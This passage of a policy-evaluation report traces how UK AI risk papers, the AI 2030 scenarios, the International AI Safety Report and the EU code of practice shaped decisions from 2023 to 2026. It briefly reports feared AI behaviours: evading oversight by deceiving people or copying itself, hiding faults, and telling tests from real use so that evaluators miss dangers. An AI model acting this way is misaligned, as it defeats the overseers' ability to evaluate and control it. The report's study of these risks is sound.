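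The first paper was published on 25 October, seven days before the Declaration. By comparison, the Foresight report on obesity came out three months before the strategy that followed it. The paper could have changed little in the Declaration, because 28 countries and the EU had to accept the text by 1 November and British representatives had been talking to other countries since early September. However, negotiators may have seen drafts of the paper before it was published.

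### The reasons that Sunak gave

Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October is the closest thing to testimony. He said the papers provided a "stark warning" about weapons, terrorism, cybercrime and, in the most unlikely cases, a complete loss of control. He stressed that they included an assessment by the intelligence agencies, but the warning about loss of control must have come from the other two papers, because Annex B does not cover it.

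Sunak said leaders had a responsibility to take the risks seriously because many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of them. He did not say that the papers had changed his mind or altered a plan. His speech is weak evidence of their effect, since a prime minister launching a set of papers would praise them whether or not they had influenced him. Donelan's comment in the press release has the same limitation. She called publication a "watershed moment" because Britain was the first country to summarise the risks formally, but she did not say whether she had used the papers.

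Sunak gave separate reasons for founding AISI. He argued that the companies were the only ones testing their models and should not mark their own homework, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also said that the taskforce and its recruits had made it possible to go further. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* likewise describes the institute as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. Sunak had almost certainly decided to found the institute before the government published DSIT's finding that governments had little capacity to check models, since he announced it the next day. The finding was still a good argument for such a body.

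Sunak was less receptive to ideas that did not fit his plans. GO-Science wrote that most of the experts it had spoken to thought policy intervention was necessary to manage the risks fully. It listed compulsory safety assessments and a duty to report the training of large models as possible measures. Sunak told his audience that Britain would not rush to regulate, as "a point of principle". GO-Science had not recommended these measures, and its paper was not a statement of policy, so he was not rejecting formal advice. Still, the government acted only on the parts of the evidence that supported more testing and research, which it was already funding.

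### The international scientific report

In the same speech, Sunak said he would propose a global panel of experts to write a report on the state of AI science. The countries at the summit agreed on 2 November to support the report. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The case for influence is stronger here than for any other decision. The Chair's Summary calls the DSIT discussion paper "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks, then describes the international report as the means of building one. The two documents have a similar form. For the discussion paper, DSIT summarised existing research and asked eight outside experts, including Bengio, to comment. Officials may have seen how much the experts disagreed and concluded that one government's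 paper would not settle anything.

The idea has other plausible sources. Sunak said that his model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up to reach a scientific consensus. A shared understanding of risk had been the summit's first objective since 4 September. The summary of the pre-summit events also describes significant benefit in a synthesis of the world's evidence, and suggests that Britain would be well placed to lead the work. However, the government last updated that summary on 31 October, five days after Sunak made his proposal, and may have emphasised the point because of it. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and sat on a scientific advisory body of the United Nations, so DSIT probably did not need its discussion paper to find him.

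### Critics of the focus on speculative risks

After the speech, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected comments from more than 20 researchers, engineers and executives. Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, thought talk of terrorism and human extinction distracted people from harms that AI was already causing. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath agreed and also disputed the science. His research, which the DSIT paper cites, attributed the apparently new abilities of language models to memory, language skill and following examples in a prompt, and he saw no hidden reasoning ability to fear. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported similar complaints that catastrophic but speculative risks still received too much attention.

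Most of this criticism applies better to the speech and the summit than to the papers. DSIT included a separate section on societal harms, and both DSIT and GO-Science reported that many experts doubted the extreme scenarios. DSIT presented loss of control as a possibility on which experts disagreed, although Stuart Armstrong, whose company works on making AI follow human intentions, said the report made a "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity.

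The papers pleasantly surprised some of the scientists. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had expected the summit to concentrate on far-fetched dangers and was relieved that the papers gave more attention to known ones, though he called their neglect of AI's environmental impact a huge oversight. Nicole Wheeler, who studies biological risks at the University of Birmingham, did not think the papers exaggerated, but she thought models built for specific tasks in biology were then more dangerous than frontier models. That is a better objection to the summit's scope than the charge of speculation.

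The government had already answered the general complaint in its scope document. It said that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered too, but that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on them, and that in Britain they came under its white paper on AI regulation. Sunak added in his speech that people need not lose sleep over extinction, but that a government should prepare for very serious consequences even when they are unlikely. This is a reasonable case for studying extreme risks, but it does not explain why those risks should have had the attention of national leaders while other harms went to existing forums. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the summit had moved long-term risks to the forefront of the debate, although it also judged the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance.

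Participants at Bletchley did discuss the critics' concerns. The Chair's Summary records that they disagreed about which risks to put first, and that some saw threats to democracy, human rights and equality as urgent in their own right. Loss of control nevertheless had its own roundtable, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists in its summaries of the first day.

### Whether the papers shaped the agenda or justified it

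The dates and wording favour the second reading. By late September, the government had chosen its subject, its two main risks and its definition of frontier AI. The papers then supplied evidence for those choices but also raised many doubts about them. The government's use of the papers was largely symbolic, although they also gave participants a common text to discuss.

| Decision or event | Date in 2023 | Grade | Main reason |
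|---|---|---|---|
| Funding of the taskforce | By September | None | Came before the papers |
| Holding the summit | By 4 September | None | Came before the papers |
| Focus on misuse and loss of control | 25 September | None | Came before the papers, and DSIT's paper shares its wording |
| Sunak's speech | 26 October | Citation | He cited the papers, but gave the developers' warnings as his reason to act |
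| Founding of AISI | Announced 26 October | Citation | The same speech cited the papers, but the institute continued the taskforce |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | Sequence | No citation, and only a weak match on disinformation |
| International scientific report | Agreed 2 November | Citation | The Chair's Summary calls the DSIT paper an initial step |

None of the decisions qualifies for the testimony grade, because Sunak cited the papers but didn't say they had affected what he did. The case for carried-over content is stronger, because the Declaration's phrase about disinformation may have come from the papers, but it is impossible to tell without the negotiators' drafts.

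The first reading is still possible for the research behind the papers. A minister who heard GO-Science's early findings in the summer might have chosen the summit's scope because of them, and the published documents would look much the same. There is also a faint sign that the papers influenced how participants thought. The Chair's Summary names sudden leaps in capability as a pressing concern alongside misuse and loss of control. The scope document does not list such leaps as a separate risk, but DSIT and GO-Science both discuss them in detail. However, the summary is the host government's account, so it is weak evidence of what the other participants took from the papers.

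Many government departments contributed to GO-Science's scenarios for 2030 while its staff were still writing them. Some officials were therefore working with this material well before the public saw it, and had more time with it than the summit's guests did.

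## The AI 2030 scenarios in British departments, 2023 to 2026

GO-Science's five scenarios describe how AI might develop by 2030 and are meant for officials to test their policies against. In June 2026 GO-Science said that departments had used them widely. It gave one detailed example, from the health department, and did not report that the scenarios had changed any policy.

### From 32 combinations to five

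To develop the five scenarios in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), GO-Science staff grouped 27 important, hard-to-predict factors into five "critical uncertainties". For each uncertainty, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and only responds to requests | An early form of AGI acts without human input and improves itself |
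| Access | Large technology companies control most systems | Start-ups and open source developers offer many systems |
| Safety | Safeguards keep pace with AI | Safeguards fall behind |
| Use | AI plays a small part in daily life and business | AI is part of many everyday activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and go separate ways |

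Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 possible combinations. GO-Science checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and removed combinations containing outcomes that did not fit together, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help GO-Science choose five that were varied and interesting enough to be useful. When staff wrote the full scenarios, they replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5.

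In one possible scenario, almost everyone uses AI that is highly capable, openly available and unsafe, and there is little international cooperation. GO-Science probably discarded this combination because the experts expected high use to go with safe systems, which people trust more; with controlled access, because large companies are better at reaching a mass market; and with global cooperation, which helps to prevent large-scale misuse. The same combination with low use is much more consistent, and it closely matches "Unpredictable Advanced AI", one of the final five scenarios.

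This example is an inference from the experts' views on which outcomes fit together best. One poor fit evidently did not rule out a combination. Another of the five scenarios, "AI Disappoints", combines slow progress with controlled access, although the experts thought slow progress fitted better with open access.

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts for this report and its paper on future risks combined, so fewer may have voted on the scenarios. It deliberately left new British policy out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own and examine the effects. It also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action.

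### The delay in publication

GO-Science developed the scenarios quickly in 2023 to feed into the Bletchley summit. The full report's cover is dated January 2024 and its text describes the summit as a past event, so GO-Science finished it after the summit. It published the report in April 2025, fifteen months after the cover date. Until then the public had only the October 2023 outline, without the full narratives or the guidance on using them.

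The delay probably mattered less inside government than outside it, because GO-Science could brief officials before publication, including those who had not contributed. Businesses and local authorities, which GO-Science also hoped would use the scenarios, had to wait for publication. The July 2024 general election replaced the ministers who had been in office when the work began.

By April 2025 parts of the report were out of date. Several of the scenarios include "key turning points in 2025", which GO-Science had written as future events. A planning template has columns for "now", "next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030, but "next year" was now 2026, so the columns were out of order. GO-Science had warned in the report that some aspects might soon become dated.

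The delay also makes influence harder to trace. A department that used the scenarios in 2024 could not have cited a published version, so a missing citation in a strategy from that year is only weak evidence that the department did not use them. GO-Science replaced the scenarios only about fourteen months after their publication.

### The replacement of June 2026

GO-Science produced the new set of scenarios with AISI and DSIT. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) compares the two sets.

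| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Progress still slows, but AI writes nearly all software code by 2030 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More attention to the benefits of open models, and slower progress |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Businesses adopt AI much more widely |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | AI becomes far less safe, a theme taken from Unpredictable Advanced AI |
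| None | Augmented Growth | New: AI is capable and mostly safe, and labour markets adapt |

In 2026 GO-Science made its most important change to the framework by adding labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty. In 2023 it had treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI, and it separated the two to avoid confusing the spread of AI with its effect on employment. The separation is useful because the Augmented Growth and Take-Off scenarios both score 4 out of 5 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for labour displacement and Take-Off scores 5. In Augmented Growth people still supervise most tasks and overall unemployment stays stable, while in Take-Off companies automate many jobs entirely and unemployment rises above recession levels.

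Events in AI drove most of the revision. GO-Science cites AI agents that can carry out long tasks, the growth in investment and use, the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a US policy that put growth ahead of safety. In the 2023 set, the lowest capability outcome for 2030 was a system limited to "call and response". AI had passed that point by 2026, so the lowest outcome in the new set is AI that automates many digital tasks. A capability score of 1 therefore means much stronger AI in the 2026 set than in the 2023 set.

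GO-Science also became more willing to describe the worst case. Its main findings in 2026 include a warning that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. The main findings in the earlier report included no such warning.

Take-Off shows how much the consistency test depends on experts' judgement at the time. It combines very unsafe AI with widespread use and almost no global cooperation, although the experts in 2023 had expected people to avoid unsafe systems. In the new scenario, people use unsafe AI because an arms race between the United States and China leads them to dismiss safety concerns, and because the AI hides its faults. Both accounts of people's behaviour are plausible. An official who had tested a policy only against the 2023 scenarios would not have considered this combination.

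There is little sign that experience of using the first set of scenarios drove the revision. GO-Science says it changed the framework, including treating jobs separately, in response to peer review. Government priorities may also have contributed, since DSIT by then housed a unit on AI and the future of work. GO-Science added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. This may have been a response to a complaint from users, but GO-Science does not say so. Experience of use is more likely to have influenced the advice on adapting the scenarios to a single policy area, because a department supplied its example.

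### What officials are supposed to do with the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three exercises in both reports. In backcasting, officials choose the future they want and work backwards to identify the steps towards it. In stress-testing, they ask how a policy would perform in each scenario. They can also test a plan against a shock, such as the failure of safety checks that everyone had expected to work.

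For example, an official might be planning a retraining scheme for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, AI displaces mainly junior staff in a few sectors, so a large scheme would waste money. In Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, so a small scheme would not meet demand. The official might start with a small scheme that automatically expands if unemployment passes a certain level.

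If a policy works in all five scenarios, the sensible decision may be to leave it alone. A lack of policy changes therefore doesn't prove that the exercises were useless, but it does make it hard to check a claim that they were widely used.

### The claim that departments used them widely

GO-Science says in three places in the 2026 report that government has used the earlier scenarios. In the foreword, Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, writes that officials across government have used them to stress-test policies. The executive summary goes a little further, describing them as "used widely across government" and in regular demand. The introduction refers to their use by departments across government. None of these passages names a department or a policy.

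The producer is making this claim about its own scenarios, in a report that encourages more departments to use them. The claim may well be true, but it resembles the unconfirmed claim about the transport department's use of earlier Foresight scenarios, except that in that case the LSE reviewers knew which department to ask. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) offers no independent support, because it summarises the new report. It also dates the first set's publication to 2023, overlooking the delay.

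In one well-documented use of the 2023 scenarios, GO-Science itself commissioned a research company to discuss them with 32 members of the public, each of whom attended two workshops. The participants put safety ahead of capability and preferred AI Disappoints because, as one said, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". GO-Science had designed the scenarios to bring out risks, so the preference for the mildest one is not surprising. It included the findings in its report as advice to policymakers, but this was GO-Science's own consultation, not use by a department.

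The detailed example in the 2026 report comes from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), which adapted the scenarios for a study of AI in health and care. Two DHSC officials supplied the account, so in this case a user of the scenarios confirms their producer's claim. DHSC interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether its versions of the scenarios were credible and what each might mean for the health and care system. It then used the interviews to refine the scenarios.

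DHSC's study is poor evidence for the claim that the 2023 scenarios were widely used. The three scenarios DHSC chose, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are from the 2026 set, so its officials were apparently working from drafts.

DHSC also did not follow the advice to test policies against all five scenarios. It left out the two in which progress slows because it considered how the health system would use advanced AI a more important question than whether such AI would exist. That made the study more manageable, but a department that expects AI to save staff time also needs to know what happens if the technology falls short of expectations.

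According to the account, DHSC wanted to test its current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. The account doesn't include the strategies DHSC tested, the actions it found or any changes it made. On this evidence, DHSC's use of the scenarios was conceptual. Officials used GO-Science's framework to examine their own field, and the immediate product was a better set of scenarios for health and care.

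GO-Science mentioned no policy that the scenarios had changed, although such an example would have been the best way to persuade other departments. This is modest evidence that it knew of no clear case. However, GO-Science may not hear what departments do after a workshop, and their internal plans and risk registers are often confidential. A public strategy that mentioned "AI on a Knife Edge" would be easy to recognise because the name is so unusual.

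The 2023 scenarios have no grade because the five grades measure influence on a decision, and no decision that the scenarios influenced has been identified. The only evidence that departments used them is the producer's own testimony. The evidence from DHSC is stronger because its study kept the names and most of the framework, and its own officials described the work. The influence of the 2026 scenarios on health policy also has no grade, because a study is not a policy decision.

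## The International AI Safety Report at the summits and the United Nations, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley agreed to support, has a worldwide audience. Each main edition has come out shortly before an AI summit. Governments have welcomed the report warmly, but there is no good evidence that it changed what they agreed at the three summits since Bletchley. Its clearest influence has been on another report, which a United Nations panel co-chaired by Bengio published in July 2026.

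### How Bengio's team writes the report

Bengio has chaired every edition. His team published an interim version on 17 May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second report in February 2026. Because the field was changing too fast for an annual report, the team also issued two short updates in 2025, one in October on new capabilities and the risks they create, and one in November on safeguards and risk management.

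More than 30 people wrote the second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so developers could comment on an assessment of their own products, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

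The British government commissioned the second report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the report's Office of the Chair. AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Bengio wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the government agreed the scientists should have complete independence. Neither edition recommends specific policies.

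This independence makes the report easier for governments to disown. Sunak's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summary of each report line by line and so find it hard to disown later. Governments do not approve Bengio's report, and each edition includes a disclaimer that it should not be taken as the view of the governments that supported it.

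Governments can still learn the findings early. Several members of the advisory panel for the 2025 edition worked for bodies that might use the report, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, Guillaume Avrin of France's national office for AI coordination and Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser. Others were academics with no obvious role in policy. An official on the panel may well have briefed ministers on a draft before a summit.

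### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Suppose officials fear that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They could require strict safeguards at once, then learn a year later that the model was no more useful than a textbook. By then companies would have paid for the safeguards and an agency would exist to enforce them, so the rule would be hard to repeal. Or they could commission a careful trial first. If it took a year, developers would probably have replaced the model before the results arrived, and officials would know only how dangerous the old model had been.

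Companies faced a similar choice in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report was also partly out of date by the time it was published. The team finished writing it on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the team finished writing.

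The dilemma gives ministers limited guidance because it does not show which mistake would be worse. Those who want to regulate and those who want to wait can both quote it. It also makes the choice look starker than it is. Governments can take cheap, reversible steps that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to report incidents. They can also agree in advance on measures that take effect only if tests reveal a certain capability. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, highlighted these "if-then" commitments as one of the practical approaches it describes.

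### Three summits

| Summit | Edition published beforehand | Gap | Support for the main text | Severe risks in the text | Highest grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim report | 4 days | 27 countries and the EU | Two kinds named, with a promise to work on thresholds | Equivalent to citation |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full report | 12 days | About 60 countries, but not the US or Britain | Praise for earlier safety summits, but no thresholds | Sequence |
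| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second report | About two weeks | 87 countries and the EU | Neither "risk" nor "safety" appears | Sequence |

Each edition came out just before a scheduled decision. Earlier evaluations of foresight suggest that this timing should help, but the gaps were probably too short for the report to have much influence. Diplomats usually negotiate a summit text for weeks or months, and by the last fortnight they are mostly trying to keep every country in agreement. By comparison, the British flood strategy came out eleven months after the Foresight report that influenced it.

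### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where Bengio's team presented the interim report. The report described deep disagreement among experts about how fast AI would improve and how likely people were to lose control of it. It also concluded that no known technique could give strong assurance against harm from general-purpose AI.

On the first day, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable and to publish their plans for staying below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

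The next day ministers issued a statement that named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers committed to working on thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in Paris. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join this statement.

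Seoul came closest of the three summits to the report's subject. However, biological weapons and loss of control had been on the agenda since Bletchley, and the idea of thresholds came from the companies. Anthropic had published a policy built around thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI did the same that December. The 16 companies are also unlikely to have settled their commitments in the four days after the interim report appeared. The report's presentation at the summit shows that governments knew of it, and a citation would show little more.

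The Seoul summit also influenced what the report covered. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, the kind of document that companies had promised at Seoul.

### Paris, February 2025

The first full report seemed well placed to influence the Paris summit. Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, and Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, signed a joint foreword saying that the report laid the foundation for important discussions there.

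The French hosts had other priorities, and the final statement concentrated on access to AI, openness, jobs and sustainability. Its supporters commended the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul, but they did not mention the report or set the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on. The report's 2025 edition had chapters on labour markets, the environment and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that do not. These were familiar subjects in French and UN policy, so their presence in both documents is not evidence of influence.

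The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security.

Nothing in the British ministers' explanation of their objection points to the report in particular, though the objection fits its chapters on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The ministers were already moving their policy towards security, and they renamed AISI three days after the summit. They may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington.

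### New Delhi, February 2026

The International AI Safety Report had stronger evidence by the time of the New Delhi summit. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. AI companies had found criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in cyber operations. Models could also more often tell a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

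The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. It covers access to computing, skills, science and energy use, and does not mention the report. The passage closest to the report's subject is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". There the signatories agree that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better, and recognise the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures. They took on no obligations, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out.

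A surviving draft suggests that late evidence had little chance of changing the declaration. EU officials circulated this revised draft, filed as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, a week after the report came out. Its passage on security is identical to the final one, so any influence the report had on that passage must have come in the preceding week or through earlier drafts.

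In his foreword, Vaishnaw wrote approvingly of model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and claimed a key role for India in global safety efforts. Two weeks later, his government hosted a summit whose declaration included neither evaluations nor thresholds. Similarly, in Paris, the host government's minister had praised the report in advance, but the final statement did not mention it. Both hosts used the report to show that they took safety seriously, then led negotiations about other things. This looks like symbolic use, although no host can dictate a text that dozens of governments have to accept.

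### Whether the United States backed the second report

Thirty countries nominated experts to the advisory panel for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition lists 29, with only the United States missing. This is easy to overlook because the 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the EU, the OECD and the UN. American researchers still helped write the 2026 edition, and American companies still reviewed it.

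The list comes with no explanation, so the Trump administration may have objected to the report, or it may never have replaced Khan, who had joined the panel under President Biden. Its representatives did dislike international regulation. At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Aletihad (2026).

The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggested that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures for governing AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the International AI Safety Report is also voluntary. The subject may have mattered more, because much of the report is about catastrophic risks and the declaration does not mention them.

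### The United Nations panel

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of two new bodies, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members took up their posts in February 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

The panel resembles Bengio's earlier project in that its members summarise research, are to publish every year and do not prescribe policy. But the UN General Assembly resolution that founded it begins by recalling a different source, the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. UN members formally agreed to create the panel as part of that Compact, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

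The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a similar account of the panel's origins. It credits the Compact and *Governing AI for Humanity*, by a UN advisory body, but not the International AI Safety Report.

This silence is only weak evidence against a link, because the UN had a reason not to draw attention to a predecessor. Secretary-General António Guterres presented the panel as "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind at the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

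The dates are better evidence. UN members agreed to the Compact four months after the interim report and four months before the first full one. In December 2023, before either edition existed, the UN advisory body had already proposed regular scientific assessments of AI. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarises two rounds of talks with member states, held on 17 January and 19 February 2025. The full report came out between them, so it could still have affected the details of the panel. The rule that the panel should be "policy-relevant" but not prescriptive is not evidence of influence from Bengio's report, because the climate panel had described its own work that way for years.

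Shared personnel are a stronger link. At least five of the new panel's 40 members had worked on the International AI Safety Report: Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Singh Gill, who had represented the UN on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, coordinates the new panel's secretariat.

### The panel's first findings

In its first findings, published on 1 July 2026, the panel concluded that AI capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers mostly design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that those using them rarely measured whether they worked.

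The panel drew on Bengio's earlier work, citing the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report in at least six passages, on subjects ranging from computing power to open-source models. Its list of 386 references includes that edition twice, under separate numbers, and the October 2025 update once. By contrast, the Paris and New Delhi texts do not cite the report.

The most important of these citations is for the evidence dilemma, which the panel presents as the main takeaway of its section on governance. The panel uses the same name for this distinctive idea and refers readers to the 2026 edition, which makes this the clearest kind of carried-over content.

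The idea changed slightly in the United Nations report. Bengio and colleagues describe risks in both acting early and waiting. The executive summary of the United Nations report mentions only the risk of waiting, which is that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to act. The section on governance adds that early decisions would lack scientific grounding, but leaves out the danger of entrenching bad measures. A diplomat who read only the United Nations report would find a stronger argument for acting now than Bengio and colleagues make.

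Bengio led both groups, so the reappearance of his idea does not show that governments have absorbed it. The idea also influenced another report, not a policy decision. Without the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel would probably still exist, but its first findings would probably have been thinner. Its members had only about three months between their first meeting and publication, so they needed existing summaries of research.

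### Common understanding and the retreat from safety

The argument that the report matters rests on conceptual use, the slow kind of influence that Weiss expected from research. Such influence would probably not show up in summit texts. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the EU disagree about a great deal, but all have nominated experts to advise on a single account of the evidence. If negotiators start from the same facts, they can spend their time on what to do about them. The report also plays a part in the European and Californian cases.

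However, the summit texts moved away from risk, although a growing common understanding should eventually affect what governments agree. In 2024 ministers described how a model might escape human control. Two years later the evidence on misuse and unreliable testing was stronger, but a much larger group of governments agreed a declaration that did not use the word "risk". Brookings concluded that New Delhi had shifted the global agenda away from safety and towards spreading AI and using it for development.

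The report probably had little to do with this retreat. American voters had elected a president who opposed much of his predecessor's AI policy. France wanted investment, and India wanted wider access to AI for developing countries. The number of countries endorsing the main summit text also rose from 28 at Bletchley to 87 at New Delhi, and larger groups usually agree on less. The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Aletihad. Because the text was written to attract as many governments as possible, it is a poor measure of what any one of them believes.

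The retreat from safety was smaller than the summit texts alone suggest, partly because some of the work had moved outside the summits. Companies were writing their own safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues noted that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements.

### The criticism that the framing is too technical

The report may also have had limited influence because many governments cared more about other questions. According to this criticism, its framing is too technical because it concentrates on what models can do and how engineers might make them safer, and gives less attention to who controls AI and who benefits from it.

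The 2026 edition is more open to this criticism than the previous one because it drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The change followed wide consultation and was made partly to complement the work of the UN panel. The report still covers jobs, human autonomy and the resilience of society, so it is not purely technical.

Vaishnaw hinted at the objection in his foreword, writing that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and fair access to data and computing power is essential. The UN panel developed the point. Its members argue that evaluators should test a system together with its tools, surroundings and users, not the model alone. They also cite a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions about governing AI.

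Most of those countries depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. Their officials can do little with the finding that pre-release tests have become less reliable, because they have no access to the models at that stage. They may find more practical use for the UN panel's evidence that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

The United Nations report covers farming, elections, child safety and the languages that AI handles badly, as well as loss of control. This breadth will not necessarily give it more influence than a narrower report, because ministers can easily choose the parts that suit them. But the General Assembly has given the panel a regular audience by requiring it to present its annual report at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

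Its members go further and call a permanent UN forum for developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The panel does not prescribe policy, but this comes close to recommending a larger role for its own parent organisation. The next AI summit will be in Geneva in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. It will be the first since the panel began to publish.

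## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The summit texts created no legal duties, but the European Union (EU) had already created some in its AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice finished in July 2025 sets out one way to do so, and Bengio helped lead the drafting. One draft cites the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, but the final safety chapter does not. The Act had named most of the risks in the code before the interim version came out.

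### The duty in the AI Act

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches many people or could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

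Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code is voluntary. A company can meet these obligations another way, and following the code does not conclusively prove that it has met them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

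The International AI Safety Report also used the term "systemic risks" in its 2024 and 2025 editions, but for broad social effects such as job losses, environmental damage and dependence on a few companies. None of the four risks that the code singles out is of this kind, so the shared term is not evidence that the report influenced the code.

### From six risks to four

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. About 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, more than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, and 4 per cent represented model providers.

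The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. The draft listed six systemic risks, which the law firm DLA Piper set out in *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The second draft followed on 19 December, the third in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The table compares the lists with the Act's recital 110, an explanatory passage on systemic risk, and with the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

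| Risk | Recital 110 | International report, 2025 | First draft | Second draft | Final chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | All four | Chapter on chemical and biological attacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Listed | Listed as loss of human oversight | Listed |
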